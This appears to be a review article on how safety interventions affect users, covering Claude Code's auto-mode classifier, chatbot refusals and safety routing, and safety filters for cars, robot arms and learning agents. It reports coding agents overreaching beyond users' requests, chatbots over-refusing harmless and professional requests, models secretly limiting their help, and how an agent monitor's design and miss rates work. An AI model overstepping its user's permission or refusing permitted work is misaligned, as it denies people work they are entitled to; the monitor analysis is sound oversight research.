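The group that set its own rules blocked the least overreach. The rules themselves caused little of this, because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask", which left the decisions for later. When asked, they approved most of the overreach. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, 133 had a participant's explicit approval. Participants even approved 24 of 56 actions that they had said before the experiment an agent should never take.

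Yan cannot say why people with their own rules approved more. They may have assumed that their rules already kept the agent within safe limits. The prompts they saw were also a selected set, because actions they had set to "never" were blocked without a prompt. But that selection cannot explain why the group blocked less overreach in total. Yan later added participants to this group alone, which weakened the randomisation, but the original participants gave a similar result. The group's difference from the group that approved every action is statistically reliable, but its difference from the AI-screened group is not after correction for multiple comparisons.

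All three groups reported a similarly high sense of control, so the group with the weakest protection did not feel any less in charge.

The experiment is weaker evidence of how much harm would follow, because the accounts and money were imaginary, the participants spent only about 11 minutes on the study, and going beyond a task is not always unwelcome. When the agent asked 31 of the rule-writers whether it could phone the airport to confirm a flight, all of them agreed. Developers with long experience of prompts may also write different rules. Many Claude Code users wrote rules that allowed nearly everything, whereas Yan's participants mostly put off the decision, but both groups' rules set few firm limits.

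### How auto mode decides

In auto mode, a classifier, which here is a second AI model, answers most permission requests in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes the steps:

1. Actions that only read or search go ahead, as do edits to files inside the project, which the developer can usually review and reverse afterwards.
2. Other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so that a persuasive explanation cannot influence the decision.
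3. A fast first check flags anything that might be dangerous. A slower second check reconsiders only the flagged actions.
4. If the second check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system goes back to asking the user.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 actions from its own employees' sessions, and it blocked 0.4 per cent of the harmless ones. Anthropic also tested it on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it missed 17 per cent, or about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent.

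The first check alone would have missed only 6.6 per cent of the overreaching actions but blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless ones. By adding the second check, Anthropic gave up some protection to avoid most nuisance interventions, as the designers of the F-16's collision avoidance system did when they delayed its recoveries to the last moment. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who asks an agent to tidy up some work, for example, has not necessarily agreed to permanent deletion.

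Even at these rates, most blocks could be mistaken. If one action in 1,000 is overreaching, the classifier correctly blocks 0.83 actions per 1,000 and wrongly blocks about four, so only 17 per cent of its blocks are justified. A doctor who saw alerts with that record would soon learn to dismiss them. In auto mode, the agent responds to most false alarms by trying another route, so the user seldom sees them and has less reason to switch auto mode off. Apart from its accuracy, this may be auto mode's most important advantage over the prompts.

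### Trusting a classifier instead of one's own review

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, except for users who had chosen another default. Anthropic reports that, among its business customers, auto mode users complete about 25 per cent more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). More productive developers may have adopted auto mode sooner, so it probably does not account for the whole difference.

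Anthropic calls the mode a substantial improvement for developers who had turned all checks off, but "arguably a regression" for those who review every action carefully. If the classifier catches 83 per cent of overreaching actions, manual review is safer only for a developer who would catch more than that. The testers in the experiment caught a far smaller share. Some developers working on important systems may catch more, and Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

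Developers who switch from manual approval to auto mode stop relying on their own judgement of each command and have to trust a classifier whose decisions they mostly never see. Wang and colleagues saw a similar problem in invisible checks. A developer may notice when the classifier blocks something, but a dangerous action that it misses looks like any other permitted action until the damage appears. Months of trouble-free use therefore reveal little about the miss rate, so developers have to rely mainly on published tests to decide whether to trust the classifier.

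Most of those tests come from Anthropic, but it has also used outside testers. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, it missed 7 per cent of these attacks, down from 12 per cent. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so the miss rate does not measure how often the classifier fails in ordinary work.

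Relying on the classifier may also make developers worse at reviewing. Wu and colleagues cite Lisanne Bainbridge, who studied industrial automation and observed that people get less practice at catching failures as a system fails less often. This matters when auto mode returns control to the user after repeated blocks, because the user must then judge an agent that has just attempted several suspicious actions. Alternatively, developers who see few prompts may take each one more seriously. The decline in refusals over long sessions somewhat supports this, but nobody has tested it with auto mode.

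### Making mistakes reversible

Another approach is to reduce the harm from a wrong approval. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them. It interrupts the user only when the agent requests access to something sensitive, such as a password file, because nobody can undo a leak. The user reviews all the changes together at the end.

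They tested it on 11 tasks in which a command had hidden destructive effects. In eight, the agent noticed the damage and undid it. In the other three, the changes stayed in the temporary area, where the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99 per cent of the time, as often as usual, and interrupted the user less.

This reduces the harm $h$ in the user's sum, so fewer actions need a prompt. It also lets the user review a record of what a command did instead of predicting what it will do, which is closer to the code review that many developers already do carefully. But more than half of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues found it difficult to review large changes or changes across many files, and half admitted that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

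## Refusals and safety routing in chatbots

A chatbot's developer decides in advance which requests it will refuse, whereas a coding agent that asks for permission leaves the decision to the user.

### What a refusal costs

A medication alert takes a few seconds of a doctor's time, but a chatbot's refusal withholds the whole answer. Most refusals protect other people, so the user usually gets nothing in return. Someone who wants help with a break-in has no reason to welcome a refusal, however much they trust the chatbot, and refusing a harmless request makes nobody safer. Safeguards for people in distress are an exception because they are meant to protect the user.

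*Over-refusal* means declining a harmless request that resembles a harmful one. It is hard to avoid because harmless and harmful requests can use the same words. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about common ways to prevent network intrusions, which could come from a company's IT specialist or from someone planning to break in. If the chatbot sees only the question, its developer can't make it refuse more intruders without making it refuse more specialists too.

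Developers can make safety blocks less disruptive by giving users a weaker answer instead of none. Anthropic's Claude Fable models, for example, pass blocked requests to an older model. This can still irritate users. TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5.2 scova più bug* describes a case in which Fable 5.1 treated a request to log in to a cloud server as high-risk and passed it to the older model, even though Fable itself had set up the account.

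### How often chatbots refuse harmless requests

Anthropic's recent models seldom refuse harmless requests in its standard tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a safety report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, shows that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused single harmless requests on sensitive topics. Anthropic also found that the previous versions, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, very rarely refused harmless requests. In its tests of cybersecurity requests to a coding agent, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but it also refused more harmless ones.

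The test on Mythos 5.1 leaves out an important source of refusals, the stricter classifiers that check requests to Fable for dangerous content. Fable is the same underlying model as Mythos but is open to everyone. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable's classifiers block most biology research and high-risk security work such as penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses. A low over-refusal rate for Mythos therefore doesn't show how often Fable blocks harmless requests.

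Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reported that the classifiers triggered in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. Outside testers found higher rates, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. The testing company Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 fell back on the older model in roughly 8 per cent of its benchmark tasks, mostly science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100 per cent of biology and cybersecurity questions.

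These figures are compatible if the blocks fall mostly on a few professions. Suppose biologists and security specialists account for 4 per cent of sessions and are blocked in every one. The average could still be below 5 per cent, with almost nobody else seeing a block. A product can therefore have a low average block rate across all users and still be close to useless for some of them.

*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how Anthropic has since rewritten its biology classifier's rules to allow more harmless uses. In early testing, Fable 5.2 produced about 55 per cent fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, with about 60 per cent fewer in cybersecurity and 40 per cent fewer in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, and if users were making similar requests, more than half of Fable 5.1's blocks were unnecessary.

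Developers and users can disagree about whether a block is a mistake. Anthropic's system card defines a false positive as a use that the classifier is not intended to block. Fable is supposed to block penetration testing, so blocking a tester who has the owner's permission is not a false positive by that definition, even though the tester loses a legitimate answer. Organisations can apply for access to Mythos, which replaces some of the burden of blocked requests with the work of applying.

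One defence of the blocks is that Fable would not have been available without them. Anthropic says that starting with a very broad biology classifier let it release the model weeks or months earlier. The commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* argues that users who object to getting the older model 5 per cent of the time should compare this with getting it all the time. That is a fair reply to someone choosing between Anthropic's models, but less persuasive if a competitor offers an equally capable model that answers the question.

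OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes training the model so that it can refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. This spares other users the extra refusals, but harmless users flagged by mistake will have more of their requests refused.

### Explaining a refusal or giving partial help

Developers can choose how a chatbot withholds an answer. Zheng and colleagues tested different ways of doing this with 480 people. Each participant put two questions to four simulated chatbots and rated every reply on seven-point scales, producing 3,840 ratings in total. The questions concerned dangerous topics, offensive language, false information and privacy. For each question, the researchers asked the participant to imagine having a harmless or malicious motive.

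Each chatbot fully answered one question and handled the other in one of four ways:

- A *flat refusal* declined without giving a reason.
- An *explained refusal* declined and gave a reason.
- *Redirection* declined but offered related information.
- *Partial help* gave general information without the specific details, and did not mention that it was leaving anything out.

Participants gave the full answers average scores of about 5.4 to 5.5 on the four measures below. The table shows how many points each alternative lost by comparison:

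| Reply | Satisfaction | Helpfulness | Perceived transparency | Willingness to use the chatbot again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | −3.45 | −3.68 | −2.63 | −2.98 |
| Explained refusal | −2.68 | −3.08 | −1.10 | −2.19 |
| Redirection | −2.74 | −2.79 | −1.77 | −2.25 |
| Partial help | −1.41 | −1.42 | −0.94 | −1.21 |

Explaining a refusal raised satisfaction by only 0.77 points over a flat refusal, compared with 2.04 for partial help and 3.45 for a full answer. Removing a needless refusal would therefore raise satisfaction over four times as much as explaining it.

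The explained refusal came close to partial help only on perceived transparency. Participants rated partial help as slightly more transparent, even though it concealed that the chatbot was withholding an answer and the explained refusal disclosed this. That result is troubling because it shows that users can give a high transparency rating when they have learned less about what the safety measure did. Someone who receives a deliberately vague answer may act on it as if it were complete, or conclude that the chatbot has no more information. Giving the same general information while admitting that details were left out would be more honest, but the experiment did not test this.

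User satisfaction is also a poor guide to whether a refusal was right. Participants preferred full answers even when imagining a malicious purpose. They judged whether a reply was ethically appropriate mainly by its form and hardly at all by the imagined motive. Many of the questions, such as how vaccines work, seemed harmless, so participants may have found any refusal absurd. People might more readily accept an explanation for refusing a request they could see was risky.

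*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which proposes a classification of refusals, cites a 2024 study by Wester and colleagues in which people also found brief denials more frustrating and less useful than replies that informed or redirected them.

Explanations may also lose their effect when refusals are common. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people an AI system's replies to 18 general questions, of which it refused none, two or four. Some participants saw only a statement that the system was unable to answer, while others were also briefly told that it had too little relevant information or conflicting information.

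With two refusals, the explanation raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. With four, the increase was only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be due to chance. Those participants saw each of the two reasons twice, and repetition may have weakened the effect, much as junior doctors stopped reading alerts whose titles they recognised. These refusals were about missing knowledge rather than safety, and people might react differently to a chatbot that seems to suspect them of something.

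Participants in the same experiment were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. Nahar and colleagues warn that training a chatbot on users' preferences could therefore teach it to guess. Training can also discourage replies that users prefer. Zheng and colleagues found that six models used to score chatbot replies, some of them widely used in training, often ranked partial help lowest, even though users preferred it to every kind of refusal.

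### The ChatGPT routing dispute of 2025

*Safety routing* means sending a user's message to a different model that the developer considers better suited to a sensitive subject. The user still gets an answer, so routing should inconvenience users less than a refusal. But when OpenAI used it in ChatGPT in September 2025, it angered many paying subscribers, who found that a different model was answering than the one they had chosen.

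OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, published on September 2, 2025, had announced that the company would route sensitive conversations within the next month to *reasoning models*, which work through a problem before answering. The Decoder reports that OpenAI presented this as a safeguard for moments of "acute distress".

*Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, a critical account by lex-au, reports that users noticed the switching on September 27. OpenAI confirmed it the next day. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that OpenAI had started testing a safety router for "sensitive and emotional topics". The router could switch to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for such conversations. Each switch was temporary and applied to a single message, and ChatGPT would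 name the active model if the user asked.

OpenAI had therefore announced the policy but did not tell users when it applied to them. Users who didn't suspect a switch had no reason to ask about it, and because the router worked message by message, learning which model wrote one reply would not tell them which wrote the next. The system also covered more conversations than the announcement had suggested, since many are emotional without involving acute distress. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that subscribers could not turn it off, and one complained of "silent overrides".

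Secrecy may explain only part of the anger. Many of those who objected were attached to an older model, GPT-4o, and had already protested in August when OpenAI made GPT-5 the default. A visible notice would have told them sooner that they had lost the model they wanted, but it would not have restored it. The complaints also don't show what most users thought. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT* says that many experts and users welcomed the safety features, while others felt that OpenAI was treating adults like children.

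In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 27, 2025), OpenAI said it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts to update the default model so that it responds better to people in distress. It reported 65 to 80 per cent fewer responses that fell short of its desired behaviour. A default model that handles these conversations well gives OpenAI less reason to switch models in the middle of one. However, the figure measures compliance with OpenAI's own standard, not whether users in distress were better off or trusted ChatGPT more.

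People's immediate reactions may understate the value of such safeguards. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of chatbot refusals in mental health support, surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals. Overall, respondents rated the long-term psychological effects of refusals more favourably than the short-term ones (4.07 versus 3.49). But many of the answers were guesses about what would happen, because only 13 of the users had experienced a refusal while seeking support.

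### Hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic had a similar dispute in June 2026. It launched Fable 5 with limits on how well the model would help build advanced AI systems. The system card disclosed the limits, but users would not know when one affected their request, as Willison (2026) pointed out the day after the launch. A developer who received a poor answer could not tell whether the model had failed or Anthropic had restricted its help.

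Tech Jack Solutions reports that by June 11, two days after the launch, Anthropic had called this the "wrong tradeoff" and replaced the hidden limits with a visible switch to Claude Opus 4.8. Software connecting to the model also began to receive a reason for the refusal. These changes made the limits more transparent but left the threshold for flagging a request the same.

A developer who can see the switch can compensate for the limit by checking the answer more carefully or using another tool. With the hidden version, the developer might have relied on an answer Anthropic had deliberately made worse. Making the switch visible can therefore help users judge how much to rely on an answer, even if they dislike what they learn.

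### Do refusals drive users to less restricted models?

If people bypass safety measures that reduce performance, those who meet too many refusals should move to a chatbot that refuses less. The experiments offer some support, but they measured only what people said they would do. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, willingness to use the chatbot again fell from 5.49 after a full answer to about 2.5 after a flat refusal. Participants gave that rating immediately after the refusal and had no real task to finish, so it may reflect momentary annoyance.

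Nahar and colleagues asked participants for an overall evaluation at the end of the session, including their trust in the system and their intention to use it in future. These evaluations did not differ significantly between systems that refused none, two or four of the 18 questions. This suggests that people can dislike each refusal and still be willing to keep using a chatbot that answers most of their questions. A security specialist whose questions are nearly all refused might judge the chatbot differently.

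Neither experiment followed participants to see which chatbot they used afterwards. The complaints about ChatGPT don't show how many subscribers left, and Fable's fallback figures count switches that Anthropic made for its users. This evidence makes it plausible that refusals drive people to less restricted models, but it doesn't show whether or how often they do.

A good measurement would need usage records from before and after a change in refusals. For example, Anthropic could compare biologists' use of Fable before and after it rewrote the biology classifier's rules. A better test would randomly assign users to the old or new classifier, if both were safe enough to release. Even then, researchers would need to know what people who stopped using Fable did instead, because they might have moved to an equally strict competitor or given up on the task.

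The effect on safety depends on which users leave the chatbot. Suppose a chatbot refuses 95 of every 100 harmful requests, and a fifth of the people it refuses get the same help elsewhere. The refusals then prevent 76 harmful outcomes instead of 95. If people with harmless requests leave, the chatbot is no worse at preventing misuse, but those people lose its other safeguards, including any help it gives in a crisis.

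Some users may be especially vulnerable to a less careful chatbot. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, people with a strong dislike of uncertainty rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the systems that refused. They were also somewhat worse at telling its true answers from its false ones.

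## Safety filters that correct a human or a learned controller

A safety filter, unlike a chatbot's refusal, can change an unsafe action slightly and let the rest through. The designer has to decide how early and how strongly the filter corrects the user. The F-16's collision avoidance system acts as late as possible and then takes full control. An experiment with racing drivers compared this kind of filter with one that starts earlier and corrects more gently.

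### The safety value and the safe set

A safety filter has to check whether an accident can still be avoided, not only whether one has already happened. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not crashed yet, but no driver could stop it in time.

The calculation starts with a *margin*, $g(x)$, such as the distance between the car and the nearest thing it must not hit. The state $x$ includes the car's speed as well as its position, and a negative margin means that an accident has happened. The *safety value*, $V(x)$, is the smallest margin the car will have from now on if it takes the safest possible actions:

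$$V(x) = \min\{g(x),\ \max_u V(f(x,u))\}$$

Here $f(x,u)$ is the state that results from taking action $u$ in state $x$. The safety value $V(x)$ is the smaller of the present margin and the value of the best state the car can reach next. The *safe set* contains every state in which $V(x)$ is zero or more, meaning that at least one sequence of actions avoids an accident. A car outside the safe set will crash whatever actions it takes, even if the crash is still seconds away.

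A similar formula rates a single action:

$$Q(x,u) = \min\{g(x),\ V(f(x,u))\}$$

This is the smallest margin the car will have if the user takes action $u$ now and the car takes the safest actions afterwards.

A *last-resort filter* leaves the user in control as long as $V(x)$ is above zero. At the edge of the safe set, it replaces the user's action with the one with the highest $Q$, whatever the user was trying to do.

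A *smooth filter* picks the action closest to the user's own that satisfies

$$Q(x,u) \ge \gamma V(x)$$

The designer limits how fast the safety value may fall by choosing $\gamma$, where $0 \le \gamma < 1$. If $\gamma$ is 0.7, an action may reduce the current safety value by at most 30 per cent in one time step. Users keep full control as long as their actions stay within this limit.

### A car approaching a wall

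Suppose a car is heading for a wall at 20 metres per second, and its brakes can take off 8 metres per second every second. It needs $20^2/(2 \times 8) = 25$ metres to stop. If $d$ is its distance from the wall and $v$ its speed, the safety value is the gap that would remain after the hardest possible braking:

$$V = d - \frac{v^2}{16}$$

At 45 metres from the wall the value is 20, and at 25 metres it is zero. At 20 metres it is −5, so the car will hit the wall whatever the driver does.

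If the driver is distracted and keeps a constant speed, the car gets 2 metres closer every tenth of a second, and the safety value falls by 2. The last-resort filter does nothing until the car is 25 metres away, then brakes as hard as it can.

The smooth filter, with $\gamma$ at 0.7 and steps of a tenth of a second, still leaves the driver alone at 33 metres. The value there is 8 and may fall to 5.6, so a fall to 6 is acceptable. At 31 metres the value is 6 and may fall only to 4.2, but at constant speed it would fall to 4. The filter therefore starts to brake lightly, then harder:

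| Time after the car reaches 31 metres | Braking by last-resort filter (m/s²) | Braking by smooth filter (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 s | 0 | 2.9 |
| 0.2 s | 0 | 4.4 |
| 0.3 s | 8.0 | 5.4 |
| 0.4 s | 8.0 | 6.1 |

Both filters stop the car in time. The smooth filter avoids the sudden jolt of the last-resort filter, but it also corrects some drivers who did not need it, such as one who would have braked hard at 26 metres. The last-resort filter would not intervene with that driver. A smooth filter therefore only suits users who mind several small corrections less than one large one.

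### From a formula to a race car

*Safety with Agency*, the 2025 driving experiment by researchers at Princeton University and the Toyota Research Institute, used Assetto Corsa, a realistic racing simulator. The filter represents the state of the race with 133 numbers, including speed, tyre slip and the position of the nearest opponent. Exact methods for computing the safety value can typically handle at most six such numbers, so the researchers trained a neural network to estimate $Q$ by trial and error. The training took more than three weeks.

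A filter built on such an estimate has no mathematical guarantee of safety, so its designers have to show by testing that it works. Because of errors in the network, the smooth filter's safety results were unsatisfactory when it searched all possible actions for the one closest to the driver's. The final version searches only 2,000 actions, on a straight line between the driver's current action and the safest action as estimated by a second network.

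The researchers also tested values of $\gamma$ from 0 to 0.9 with an AI driver. Higher values made the drive smoother but changed the driver's inputs more. The researchers chose 0.7 as a compromise, a value they had also preferred in their own trial drives.

### What happened to 83 drivers

The study divided 83 people into three groups with similar average driving experience. Each person drove in three sessions. The first and third lasted five minutes each, and nobody had a filter. In the second, which lasted ten minutes, 29 people drove with the smooth filter, 29 with the last-resort filter and 25 with no filter. The researchers told all participants that they might receive AI assistance in the second session, so that expecting help would affect every group.

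Participants drove a powerful BMW around the Silverstone circuit against a slower Mazda, which encouraged them to overtake. Leaving the track or hitting the other car counted as a failure. After each session they rated their experience on five-point scales.

| Outcome in the second session | Smooth filter compared with no filter | Smooth filter compared with last-resort filter |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per minute | Fewer | No significant difference |
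| Measured jerkiness of the car | No significant difference | Lower |
| Feeling of control | No significant difference | Higher |
| Feeling that the drive was smooth | No significant difference | Higher |
| Satisfaction | Higher | Higher |
| Trust in the assistant | Higher | No significant difference |

The smooth filter intervened during 30.3 per cent of the driving time and the last-resort filter during 19.7 per cent. The smooth filter made smaller changes, averaging 0.184 against 0.305 on a scale that combines steering, throttle and brake. If these averages cover only the moments of intervention, the two filters changed the drivers' inputs by nearly the same total amount. The drivers' feeling of control would then have depended more on the size of individual corrections than on their total.

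The smooth filter intervened more often than the last-resort filter, yet its drivers felt more in control. Drivers with the last-resort filter also felt less in control than they had in the first session. These results complicate the idea that users mainly object to frequent interventions.

*Safety with Agency* concludes that the smooth filter does not reduce the feeling of control compared with no filter. The evidence for this is weaker, because the group with no filter gave the highest average rating, and groups of 25 to 29 people may be too small to detect a modest reduction.

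The smooth filter significantly reduced how often drivers left the track, but not how often they collided. The researchers had not trained it against opponents who deliberately cause crashes, because a filter that guarded against a deliberate crash by every nearby car would make overtaking impossible.

### Trust and predictability

Drivers with the smooth filter trusted their assistant significantly more than drivers with no filter did, but the drivers with no filter had no assistant and were rating help they had only been told they might receive. Comparing the two filters is a better test of whether gentler corrections build trust, and trust did not differ significantly between them.

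Drivers rated the last-resort filter as significantly less predictable than having no filter, which is unsurprising because without a filter there are no unexpected interventions. The predictability scale was also poor. It asked drivers whether the assistant's actions were predictable and whether they were sometimes surprising. Answers to the two items should have been opposite, but often were not. The scale scored 0.175 on a standard measure of consistency, for which researchers usually want at least 0.70. The trust scale scored 0.683, and the interpretability scale, which covered whether the assistant's actions made sense, scored 0.562.

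Both filters gave drivers the same visual information. Whenever a filter intervened, arrows on the screen showed whether it was steering further left or right than the driver and whether it was braking more or less, with longer arrows for larger changes. The study therefore varied the intervention while keeping the transparency the same.

Arrows showed drivers with the last-resort filter exactly how much it had changed their inputs, but its corrections were abrupt, and these drivers still felt less in control than those with the smooth filter. The arrows may have helped both groups, but the study cannot show this because every group with a filter also had arrows. Hiding the arrows from half the drivers with each filter would have separated the effects of transparency and smoothness.

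The researchers argue that drivers can lose confidence in help even when it is technically effective, and cite drivers who switch off lane keeping because it bounces the car between the lane markings. Their own experiment did not test whether drivers would switch the filter off, because each driver had the assigned filter for the whole session. Drivers who crashed in the simulator also only had to restart, so they had less reason to accept unwelcome help than they would have on a real track.

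### Driving without the filter afterwards

The third session tested whether drivers had come to depend on the filters. The group that never had a filter got faster with each session, probably through practice. Both filter groups drove their fastest laps in the second session, and in the third they were slightly slower than the group without a filter. None of these differences was statistically significant.

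*Safety with Agency* describes this pattern as a tendency towards over-reliance. Over-reliance here means accepting wrong corrections, and slower laps without the filter do not show that drivers did this. They may have had less practice at judging corners for themselves, which would still matter if a filter failed or a driver changed to a car without one. A ten-minute session is too short to show how much skill a driver would lose over months.

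### A filter for a robot arm

Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026) later tested a safety filter with ten people controlling a simulated robot arm in virtual reality (*A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*). The task was to put three cubes in a basket without hitting nearby obstacles. In some trials, software blended the participant's movements with its own suggestions.

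Blending the operator's command with the software's can produce an unsafe command even when each is safe on its own. If the operator moves left around a post and the software suggests moving right, the average may go straight into the post. The filter therefore checked the combined command and changed it where necessary to keep the arm clear of obstacles.

Some participants liked having no assistance or obstacle avoidance, while others liked the blended control with the safety filter. The filtered version received the highest average score for workload, control, assistance and safety combined, but none of the differences between versions was statistically significant. The abstract reports higher trust, although the questionnaire the paper describes had no separate question about trust.

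The version with the fewest collisions used the safety filter without the software's suggestions. It seems that the filter improved safety, while the suggestions added some of the risk that the filter then had to remove. Operators who disliked the suggestions might still have wanted the filter, so a product that offers both should let people switch them off separately.

In tests without a human operator, Guler and colleagues found that their filter kept the arm clear of obstacles better than a method that only penalised closeness, but made its movements jerkier. Strictly enforcing a safe distance can force the arm to take a detour. The Princeton filter partly avoided jerky movements by staying close to the inputs of human drivers, who can only turn a wheel or press a pedal so quickly.

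### Shields for learning agents

A safety filter can also correct software that learns by trial and error, a method called *reinforcement learning*. The agent tries actions and gradually learns which ones earn rewards. Because it has to try bad actions to learn that they are bad, researchers often add a *shield*, which blocks actions that are too dangerous.

To build a shield, they need a model of how likely each action is to lead to each next state. The risk of taking action $a$ in state $s$, looking $h$ steps ahead, is

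$$\text{risk}(s,a,h) = \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s') \times \text{risk}(s',h-1)$$

where $P(s,a,s')$ is the probability of moving to state $s'$. The formula averages the risks of the possible next states, assuming that the agent takes the safest actions from then on. The shield permits an action if its risk is no higher than a limit chosen by the user.

The agent cannot remove the shield, so it does not have to trust it. But a developer or operator can remove it, and may be tempted to if the shield keeps blocking actions for no apparent reason. Shields are typically large lookup tables that list the permitted actions for every state, so reading one gives little idea of why it blocked an action.

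Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace the table with a hierarchy of small decision trees. A *decision tree* is a series of simple questions, such as whether an obstacle is less than 5 metres away, that leads to an answer. The first tree sorts states into four categories:

- In a *safe* state, every action is within the risk limit.
- In a *critical* state, some actions are within the limit and others are not.
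- In a *dangerous* state, every action exceeds the limit, but no accident has happened yet. The shield then permits only the least risky action.
- In an *unsafe* state, the accident or other violation has already happened.

Their main example is an agent at position 3 that wants to keep its speed as it approaches an object at position 7. The shield blocks this, and an operator asks why. The explanation has three levels:

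1. The first tree shows that the state is critical because the object is between 3 and 10 metres away.
2. The second shows that braking is the only safe action because the object is less than 5 metres away. At a greater distance, keeping the same speed would also be safe.
3. The third shows what would happen if the agent kept its speed. It would move to position 5, and from there even braking would lead to a collision within two steps.

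The operator learns from the third tree that position 5 is already outside the safe set, even though the agent would not yet have hit anything. The example of the car and the wall shows the same distinction.

The trees can also show how close a decision was. In another test, an agent had to cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole, with a small chance of slipping at each step. The shield blocked a move north because the move's risk was at least 8 per cent and the limit was 7.5 per cent. An operator who saw those figures could reasonably decide that the limit was too strict.

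The trees are much smaller than the tables they replace. For a simulated car on a three-lane highway, the lookup table had 232,216 entries, while a single tree covering the whole shield had 555 nodes, or points where the tree tests a condition or returns a result. The hierarchy's first tree had 57 nodes, and its second-level trees averaged about 45 each.

Rieder and colleagues measured how explainable a shield was by counting the nodes in its tree, and left a user study to future work. A smaller tree is probably easier to read, but a hundred nodes may still be too many for an operator who has to decide quickly. The questions in the tree also need to make sense to people. Users supplied some of the clearest ones in advance, such as one about the distance to the nearest hole.

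The first two levels reproduce the shield's decisions exactly, so an operator who understands them knows what the shield will do. But those decisions depend on the shield's model of the world. If the model assumes better brakes than the car has, the shield may permit an unsafe action, and the trees will clearly explain why it did.

*Increasing Transparency of Reinforcement Learning using Shielding for Human Preferences and Explanations* (2023) proposes a shield for robots that also considers the user's preferred actions and gives an explanation every time it replaces the robot's chosen action. Explaining every intervention tells users about changes they might not have noticed, but it could also become so repetitive that people stop reading. Rieder and colleagues' method avoids some of this repetition by giving more detail only when the operator asks for it.

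### What 270 people understood

*xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these studies on explanations, tested how well people understood a learning agent's safety behaviour. The researchers argue that practitioners may disregard safety systems they do not trust, and that explanations build this trust. They divided 270 participants among nine combinations of three types of explanation and three methods of protecting the agent.

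Participants watched videos of a simulated agent that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. It succeeded under normal conditions and failed when an attack forced it to take bad actions. With a safety method added, it succeeded despite the attack. Participants received one of three explanations:

- A *local* explanation gave the agent's expected reward and risk at particular moments.
- A *global* explanation showed its overall strategy as a graph, with situations as boxes and actions as arrows.
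- The combined explanation, xSRL, added the reward and risk figures to the graph. For some protected agents, it also labelled each action as motivated by the task or by safety.

Participants then answered questions about what the agent would do in a risky situation, why, and whether it would reach the goal safely. They earned 10 cents for each correct answer on top of a base payment of $1.50. Finally, they said which of two agents they thought was safer.

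| Explanation | Correct answers about unprotected agents | Correct answers about protected agents | Participants who picked the safer agent, by protection method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 48% | 69% | 40–93% |
| Global | 60% | 74% | 80–90% |
| Combined (xSRL) | 60% | 77% | 70–90% |

The combined explanation beat the local explanation on the comprehension questions, but it was no better than the graph alone for unprotected agents and only slightly better for protected ones. The graph alone was also at least as good as the combined explanation for identifying the safer agent in two of the three comparisons. Shefin and colleagues still take these results as confirmation that the combined explanation works best.

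The comparison for protected agents is uncertain because the paper's figures conflict. The paper reports an overall accuracy of 73.7 per cent for the graph, but the graph's results for the three protected agents average 64.5 per cent. If the lower figure is correct, the combined explanation had a much larger advantage over the graph.

A more serious problem is that every participant received some kind of explanation, so the study cannot show how much any explanation helped compared with the videos alone. Participants had watched the unprotected agent fail and the protected one succeed, so they may have been able to pick the safer agent without an explanation.

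The study measured understanding and judgement, which is more than asking people whether they liked an explanation. But participants never had to rely on an agent, stop one or decide whether to leave its protection on. Someone who can correctly explain why an agent avoided an obstacle might still not let it keep driving.

The explanations were also often inaccurate. The graph correctly predicted 63 per cent of the unprotected agent's actions under normal conditions and 43 per cent during an attack, but only 32 to 34 per cent of the three protected agents' actions. Participants nevertheless answered more questions correctly about the protected agents. They may have understood the general strategy, but anyone who used the graph to predict a protected agent's next move would usually have been wrong. People who trust an agent because of such an explanation could easily trust it too much.

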